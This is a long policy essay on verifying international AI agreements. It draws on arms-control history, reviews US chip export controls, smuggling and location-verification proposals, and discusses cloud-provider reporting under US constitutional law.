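Iraq had spent years obstructing inspectors, even though it had no active weapons programmes by 2003. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that it was protecting Saddam Hussein rather than hiding weapons. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also ran his bodyguard. Thorough inspections would therefore have shown his enemies how to reach him. American officials mostly took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

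Coe and Vaynman think that this transparency–security trade-off, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board also expects in AI verification, explains why arms control is rare in general. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the agreement. They set this out in a mathematical model, in which one state might arm itself secretly and another monitors it. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains and losses, the monitored state will not cheat if

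[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that monitors detect unfinished work in that period. S is the most the state could lose if the deal collapsed, G is its gain from getting the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the deal ends if the work succeeds or is detected. The right side is the expected gain.

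Suppose that S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If secret work has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitors need at least a 22% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 20%, they need at least 63%. If any monitoring with more than a 50% chance of detection would expose too much about the state's defences, the two sides could agree on monitoring for the slower programme but not for the faster one. Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible when there is no danger of exposure, however tempting the weapon is.

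For AI, a short breakout time corresponds to a high λ. Anything that lengthens breakout time, such as having fewer untracked chips, reduces the monitoring an agreement needs and so makes the agreement easier for a suspicious military to accept.

The historical evidence fits the model fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Limits on those would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had. The 2003 Iraq war is harder to fit, because Coe and Vaynman assume that thorough enough inspections would have satisfied the United States. The IAEA had largely resolved the question of Iraq's nuclear programme by then, but the United States invaded anyway.

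### When better technology helps

Better monitoring technology eases the trade-off if it makes cheating easier to detect without exposing many other secrets. Satellites did this during the Cold War. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to freeze their nuclear forces in 1964 but succeeded in similar talks a few years later, once they could use satellites to count missile silos without entering each other's bases.

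Satellites could not reliably track the mobile missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union banned in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two countries agreed instead to monitor a single missile factory with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments accepted that risk.

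A camera that showed inspectors everything inside the factory would have detected more cheating than the sensor, but neither side would have allowed it. A neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying could also ease the trade-off, if both sides trusted it. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but the CIA infiltrated it, which shows how easily such trust can break down.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

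Like nuclear safeguards, an AI agreement would have to check that declarations are both correct and complete. Inspectors confined to agreed rooms in declared data centres could miss a hidden cluster next door, as the IAEA missed hidden nuclear work at Tuwaitha. Reports from exporters would be as valuable as they are in the nuclear case. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, points out that the world has nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC, and this concentration of the chip industry should make some parts of verification easier.

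The largest difference between nuclear and AI controls is that physics fixes how much nuclear material a bomb needs, whereas the computing needed for a given level of AI ability shrinks each year. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its rough measure of how much is enough for one weapon. Nuclear technology has also improved, and Rosenthal and colleagues say cheaper enrichment undermined some of the technical choices behind the original safeguards. But would-be bomb makers still need uranium or plutonium, and almost nobody else has a use for weapons-grade material. Whether AI controls could stay as unintrusive for the public as the IAEA's therefore depends on how long dangerous AI needs large amounts of specialised hardware.

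AI inspectors would also lack some of the IAEA's best tools. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth years later. A finished training run leaves no such residue, and its records are files that the owner can delete or forge.

Data centres also hold more unrelated secrets than enrichment plants do. One building may contain hospital records, a bank's accounts and a defence ministry's files, all on similar machines. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when, as here, a restricted activity resembles ordinary work and takes place beside other secrets. As an extreme way to avoid the trade-off, they mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. This would have been easier to verify than a limit on military vehicles, but ruinously expensive. The equivalent for AI would be to dismantle every AI chip.

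Brundage thinks that an inspectorate could follow the ten largest data centres quite easily but would struggle with the largest thousand. He also suggests that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or minutes, though he says nobody knows. If he is right, an inspector who arrives on 24 hours' notice will be too late.

### What inspections could not settle in Iran

Iran shows that even good inspections may not prevent a war. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted close monitoring of its reactors and enrichment plants, but not of the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Coe and Vaynman defend this omission, arguing that access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack, so a stricter deal might have been impossible. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later stopped applying the Additional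 Protocol.

Inspectors could still measure much of what Iran was doing with its uranium, but not its intentions. Brundage notes that the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, even though hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings. Inspectors can only report facts, and governments must decide how to respond. But Brundage thinks the war might not have happened if the 2015 deal had still been in force.

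On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined. By November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that Iran had not accounted for its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station.

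The bombing destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, but it also left the outside world knowing much less about the uranium. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's envoy replies that this blames the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Both sides have an interest in their version. Still, a government that expects more air strikes has a reason to hide its uranium whether or not it wants a bomb.

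Data-centre owners could face the same problem. An air force could choose targets from the same chip registry that inspectors use to decide which buildings to visit. The registry would add little risk for the largest sites, which anyone can find on a satellite picture, but more for the smaller ones, where inspectors would need it most.

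## United States chip export controls and the late turn to tracking

Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China without any system for tracking them after sale. These export controls are the closest thing to a real-world test of controlling chips without tracking them. The test is imperfect because the controls are one country's policy rather than an agreement, and because American officials cannot search buildings in China. By late 2026, both Congress and Nvidia were trying to add tracking.

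### What the controls restrict

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and it expected to refuse them. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because those chips depend on American designs and equipment. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips, but BIS restricted those too a year later.

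The 2023 rules classify chips mainly by "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, far above the main threshold of 4,800. An exporter can calculate this score from a specification sheet, but it is much harder to know where the chip is a year later.

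In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed the controls and began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Its conditions included identifying customers, certifying the buyer's security and having a third party test the chips. These are weak forms of monitoring, and none provides a continuing check on where the chips are. Testing establishes what is being shipped, while the other two conditions rely largely on what sellers and buyers tell the department.

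The conditions have barely been tested in practice. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s. In February, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) argued that the sales would help Chinese developers in the short term but did not appear to be weakening China's drive to make its own chips.

Enforcement could greatly reduce China's supply. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, compares the computing power installed in the United States with what Chinese firms can use at home and abroad. It estimates that ending H200 licences and stopping smuggling and unregulated remote access would widen the American lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the lead could be 5 to 17 times, depending mostly on how many chips China makes.

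### How chips reached China anyway

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In the interview, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI and the think tank CNAS then built statistical models to account for undiscovered schemes.

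The result depends heavily on that allowance. The true total is twice the known amount if investigators have found half of all smuggling, and ten times if they have found a tenth. Feldgoise says the evidence does not show which is closer, so 450,000 is best read as a rough indication of scale. That many chips would fill fifteen of the 30,000-chip training clusters described earlier. If the average smuggled chip was as powerful as an H100, they would also provide about 2.5% of the computing power added worldwide in those two years, more than the 1.5% that Plan A would allow to escape tracking.

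The structure of the chip trade makes smuggling easier. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips sold abroad, so American police have few chances to intercept them. A chip may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it.

C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced some of these routes through procurement records, trade data and company registers. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, describes three:

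- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the sellers were companies without the proper credentials.
- Traders diverted 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
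- Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Its tangled ownership includes people who may have ties to China.

The universities paid about $30,000 a chip. At that price the 50 shipments held perhaps 440 chips, so the first two routes account for about 500, roughly a thousandth of the estimated total. Kondi warns that the findings almost certainly understate the problem, since they count only chips that someone named in a document. The money Megaspeed spent on imports would have bought about 150,000 chips, but whether importing chips into Southeast Asia amounted to smuggling depended on who used them afterwards.

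Other cases were larger. A vendor in Shenzhen arranged a shipment worth more than $100 million, according to a *New York Times* report cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Nvidia was slow to acknowledge the smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of its newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was taking place. Caro (2026) argues in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that Nvidia had grown rich by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up.

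### How a chip can prove where it is

The leading proposal for tracking exported chips relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it and sends the reply back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from a holder of that chip's key, and measures how long the exchange took.
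4. The delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

If a signal's round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × *t* kilometres away, because light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways. The chip is usually closer, since signals travel about a third more slowly in optical fibre and network equipment adds delays.

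Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. If a server there gets a chip's reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot speed one up to make a chip seem closer. A slow reply may only mean that the network is congested, so it justifies further questions but does not prove smuggling.

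The accuracy of locating a chip by ping depends on having servers nearby. A ping from Singapore, for example, could not distinguish a data centre in northern Vietnam from one across the border in China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a CSET estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually good enough for export controls, which mostly depend on which country a chip is in. An AI agreement would need more precision. Inspectors would still have to visit, because a ping could not show whether a chip was in a declared data centre or in a warehouse across town.

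IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by a US think tank, preferred timed signals to satellite positioning because they are harder to fake, although less precise. It also recommended combining them with a central chip registry. That combination would cover some of the method's weaknesses, but several would remain:

- **Stolen keys.** Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, as Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn. A cheap computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. They propose identifying chips by their physical quirks instead, and their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests.
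- **Silence.** An owner can disconnect a chip from the internet. The server learns that the chip has stopped answering but not where it went.
- **Old chips.** Nvidia says that only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support the signed reports used by its own tracking tool, according to Voltgrid News. The H100 and H200 are older.

The method is not very intrusive for the public. It involves the owners of advanced chips and reveals roughly which city each chip is in, but nothing about what the chip computes. The main privacy risk comes from linking the locations to a list of named owners, and that link would also make the locations useful to an investigator.

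### CSET's comparison of tracking methods

In October 2026, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares methods of checking where exported chips are. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and checks the chips | Yes |
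| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends hardware to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory software | A program reports which chips an owner has | No |
| Satellite positioning | A receiver works out its position from GPS signals | No |
| Network mapping | Software infers location from nearby networks | No |
| Timed pings | Servers measure how long a chip takes to reply | Yes |

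None of the rejected methods was secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. CSET recommends that BIS let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria, which for now would mean inspections or pings.

To compare the costs of inspections and pings, the researchers estimated how many diverted chips each method would find in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Pings found at least as many chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. This result strongly favors pings, but it comes from a model of a system that no government has yet operated, and it would be less reassuring if smugglers learned to extract keys cheaply.

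CSET's Feldgoise expects tracking to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. CSET also wants physical inspections to continue as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exporters of advanced AI chips to have some way of checking whether the chips had reached a forbidden destination. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes extensively from the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026.

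That version applies only to advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The permitted "chip security mechanisms" can use software, firmware, hardware or physical checks, including pings and periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department decides which mechanisms to require and may require just one. Companies must tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted location, or when there are signs of tampering.

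The committee gave the government more time than the original bill had:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Use of stronger mechanisms judged appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

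If the March version became law in December 2026, basic checks might not start until December 2027 and stronger ones until the end of 2030. At recent growth rates, the world's stock of AI chips would more than triple before the basic checks began.

Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects to the word "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment, so inspections need to be random or at very short notice. The nuclear inspections in Iraq showed that this concern is sound, but it applies to how the department might use the law, since the quoted definition allows surprise audits. Moving two-tonne systems before a visit would also be harder than hiding documents, though an owner might borrow chips to reach the expected count.

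Another provision of the bill, which matters more for a future agreement, would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this to be compulsory because such records could later help to verify a treaty. They would be only a partial help, because a register of exports would leave out chips in American data centres, and China would be unlikely to accept a system that tracked other countries' chips but not those of its main rival.

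The bill also limits the tracking system to observation. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an American advocacy group's defence of the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. A later Congress could still add controls to equipment that companies have already installed.

### Whether tracking is ready to use

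The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia was apparently more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

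Foster supports the bill and is the only public source for the conversation, so his account is not conclusive. But the two descriptions could both be true. Engineers can make a chip sign a message fairly easily, but nobody has shown that a worldwide system would catch determined smugglers. Governments could wait for that evidence or gather it by starting to track chips. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several methods that governments could introduce in about a year, including timed signals, video checks and inspections. The bill also lists inspections, so doubts about timed signals are a weak reason for doing nothing.

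On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States, smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips, to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool's records feed into BIS audits and that the announcement was a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

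Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have moved into China in two years. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin, which chips it will cover or what will happen to companies that refuse. The tool also relies on chips' signed reports about themselves, so it appears closer to the inventory software that CSET considered insecure than to a system in which independent servers time pings to the chips.

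Meanwhile, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the tracking requirements will probably become law, though negotiators may have changed the deadlines in the March version.

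### What enforcement relied on instead

Without tracking, BIS has looked for smugglers through trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips, companies' disclosures of their own violations and visits to foreign buyers. These methods have led to indictments, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained for tracing chips through many countries and companies.

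Reuters reported in 2025 that American authorities had hidden location trackers in chip shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). An open tracking requirement would collect data on far more companies than this covert tracking, but it would also give them notice and rules they could challenge in court.

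The Megaspeed case shows how much depended on the discretion of a few officials. The company was under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. In November 2026 news reports revealed that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang has denied sharing sensitive information. According to Rhodium Group, other reports alleged that the Commerce Department had paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and had delayed for months a decision to put the company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named firms. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the list on 23 November, after the scandal broke.

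A chip registry could have made such a delay harder to defend by giving officials a continuing record of any missing chips, but it would not have forced them to act. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls can substitute for institutional enforcement, and on this evidence they can do so only in part.

The burden also spread to buyers whom nobody had accused of smuggling. The November rule on remote access requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers at higher risk of diversion. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company, complained of "vilifying an entire region" and said that honest Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks now faced another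 layer of compliance. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, describes a report in The Information that Nvidia has begun demanding lists of neoclouds' customers before it allocates chips. Such a list reveals more about private business than a chip's approximate location does.

### Would tracking have replaced these measures?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that tracking would reduce the need for broad export restrictions. According to the CAIS Action Fund, without tracking, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which drives buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. With tracking, it could approve sales to a Malaysian company and check that the chips stayed in Malaysia. Rudometkin's reaction supports this argument. He said his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence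 if that helped its customers get approval. Tracking can replace broad restrictions if governments treat it as a route to easier licences.

So far, tracking has mostly supplemented other controls. The defence bill that contains the tracking requirement would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, require licences for remote access and press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Nvidia is keeping its site visits alongside Fleet Intelligence and creating a team to assess the security risks of its customers. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with the licence verified before the chip could connect. Critics of early tracking fear this kind of expansion from observing chips to controlling their use.

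The late start may partly explain why restrictions have accumulated. Congress is adding tracking after years of smuggling and in the middle of a scandal, when legislators have little reason to relax other measures. If tracking had begun in 2022, BIS might have trusted buyers in Malaysia and Singapore enough not to restrict them. But hawks in Congress might have wanted the same restrictions anyway, because many of them are meant to slow China's AI development as well as catch smugglers.

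Earlier tracking would have helped most with the chips already in China. American officials cannot inspect them, and a requirement that begins in 2027 will not reach them. If the estimate of 450,000 is roughly right, a future agreement between the United States and China would begin with a large stock of chips that Washington could not locate and that their owners had good reason to hide. Only the Chinese government could search for them. So far the extra scrutiny has been on exporters, resellers, data centres and their customers in third countries. There is no sign in these cases of police searching ordinary homes for AI chips, but that is weak evidence of how intrusive an agreement covering small clusters inside the United States would be.

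Even perfect location records would have missed Chinese customers who rented chips abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running services for an American company or might be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would send the same replies to a trusted server in both cases, so officials would need customer information from the cloud company to tell them apart.

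## Reporting by cloud providers and the constitutional limits on it

A chip's location does not show who is renting it, but the cloud provider has to know who its customers are to bill them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a government could learn a lot about AI training by requiring a few cloud providers to report on their customers. How much it could learn this way depends on what providers already know and on constitutional law, which in the United States treats a customer's billing records very differently from the customer's data.

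### What a provider knows without opening customer data

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, interviewed six cloud providers and read the privacy policies of several. They describe five kinds of information that a provider might use:

| Information | Examples | Does the provider collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, address, payment card, IP address | Yes | Often, with false details |
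| Billing | Type of chip, hours rented | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably by running more slowly |
| Single machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably by running more slowly |
| Content | Code, training data, settings | No | Providers normally cannot look |

A cloud provider can calculate the most a customer could have computed from billing records alone. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days could perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and about 10²⁵ at a realistic 40% of peak. The provider can therefore certify that nobody used those chips for a complete training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, without knowing what they were used for.

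The customer might still have done a quarter of the run with that provider and the rest with competitors. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring", in which criminals split a bank deposit into amounts too small to report. They want providers to record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total amount of computation, and to keep records in a standard form that a regulator can combine.

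It is harder to infer what the chips were doing. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanging data in regular patterns. Researchers used measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT system to train software that told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Others reached similar accuracy on scientific computing jobs, sometimes from power use alone. Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator.

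Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms, which supports that caution. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 large jobs a year, ten of which are training runs it must report, and its software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would correctly flag nine or ten training runs and wrongly flag about 500 other jobs. The provider could reduce the false alarms by checking only customers with enough chips for a frontier run and asking them to declare their purpose, as Heim and colleagues suggest. Some would remain, however, and a wrongly flagged customer might have to reveal its code or data to clear itself, even if the provider had initially monitored only electricity use.

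Some developers own their data centres. Heim and colleagues would give Google's or Meta's internal computing division the same duties as an outside provider. That would close a loophole, but it would leave the regulator relying on a company's reports about itself.

### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs. It also required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100s. Cloud providers had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

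The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), set out how reporting by cloud providers would work. It also drew on an order against foreign hackers that President Trump had signed on 19 January 2021. Providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, whatever the customer was computing. A report on a training run would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. According to Heim and colleagues, critics thought the universal identity checks would do little against hackers and would harm privacy and American cloud companies.

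The proposal required both a training run's compute and the model's capabilities to be considered in deciding whether the run was reportable. The model had to have capabilities that could aid malicious cyber activity, and the examples of such activity ranged from denial-of-service attacks to misinformation. In *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) argues that the capability requirement reaches much further than a compute threshold. A provider can calculate from its bills whether a customer used 10²⁶ FLOP. To judge whether the finished model would be good at deceiving people, the provider might have to examine the training data or the model itself.

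Providers would have had to report only what they knew. But *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from wilful blindness. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, mentions significant civil and criminal penalties. A provider worried about liability would have had good reason to examine its customers' work more closely than the text required.

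Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His own 2021 order still authorized the proposal, but the department was slow to adopt it. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, listed it as not yet enacted in March 2025, and Lu still called it a draft that autumn.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

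The Commerce Department returned to the subject through export controls. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 required recipients of chips licensed for China to check who was using them remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, covers chips outside China that Chinese companies rent. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this second rule, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

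Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials decide each application case by case. Other provisions extend or limit the requirement:

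- A data centre that takes on such a customer after it has received its chips must get a licence then.
- A data centre that was already serving one has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including indirect owners.
- Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, are exempt.

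The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres. That equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, these chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but about 38 days for one of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

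The rule depends mainly on who the customer is and how much computing it gets, so a data centre can mostly comply without learning what a model can do. But a data centre that uses the exemption for recommender systems has to know what its customer is running. A signed declaration would be the least intrusive evidence of this and also the easiest to fake.

The department also avoids most constitutional objections by regulating chips abroad. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment does not protect a non-resident foreigner's property overseas, and in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But an arms-control agreement would have to cover American developers at home, who could invoke both amendments.

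### Reporting and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and it restricts a private company only when the company acts as the government's agent. Courts have worked out much of that distinction in cases about child sexual abuse images. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them but not to look for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google was therefore not a government agent when it scanned files for known images. In another case, Facebook's statement that it had its own business reasons for scanning was enough by itself for the court to reach the same conclusion about Facebook.

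Lu infers that a cloud provider could report training runs it already knew about without becoming a government agent. A law that made providers examine training data might make them government agents, since there is no public sign that they do this for their own purposes. If software flags a training run and no employee checks it, officials who open the data may see more than the company did. Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant first.

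If the provider is acting for the government, a court must decide whether its customer had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Customers can encrypt stored files with keys that the provider does not have, and they can use "confidential computing", in which the hardware shields data from the provider even during processing. Lu thinks that these precautions are like locking a briefcase, which courts have treated as a sign that the owner expects privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which does not stop the police from reading a letter. Lu replies that people can learn a language but cannot guess a good key. The Supreme Court has also become more protective of digital records since 2001, and in 2014 it required police to get a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone. But no court has settled how the Fourth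 Amendment applies to encrypted data in the cloud.

However, under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the telephone numbers a person dialed, which the phone company recorded for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat chip hours, payment details and usage logs the same way, so officials could demand them without a warrant, but encrypted files would still be protected.

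Customers might also consent to searches by accepting a provider's terms of service. One federal court found that a Microsoft user had done so, but another held that an email company's right to read messages did not end its customers' privacy rights. Amazon, Microsoft and Google tell cloud customers that customers control their own data, and none of them says it will monitor content for the police. Lu therefore doubts that the present terms amount to consent. The companies could rewrite them, but customers' consent would seem weak if the law required every large provider to use the same wording.

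### Forced reports and forced decryption

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government can make a business disclose factual, uncontroversial information if the burden is not excessive. A log of chip hours would easily qualify. Lu expects judges to be stricter about a rule that makes a company give its opinion on whether a customer's model could help criminals, because such an opinion is not a plain fact. If Lu is right, the capability test in the 2024 proposal was open to challenge under both amendments.

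Lu's boldest claim is that the government cannot make a provider write software to decrypt its customers' data. The FBI tried something similar in 2016, when it got a court order requiring Apple to help unlock a gunman's iPhone. Apple contested the order, but the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone. The legal question remains open, as *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) points out.

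Lu argues that computer code can be a form of speech, and that a company forced to write a back door would be contradicting its own public promises about privacy. A court that agreed would allow the order only if it were narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. National security is a compelling purpose, but a back door into every customer's data is hardly a narrow way to find a handful of dangerous projects. Determined customers could also get around the back door by adding their own encryption.

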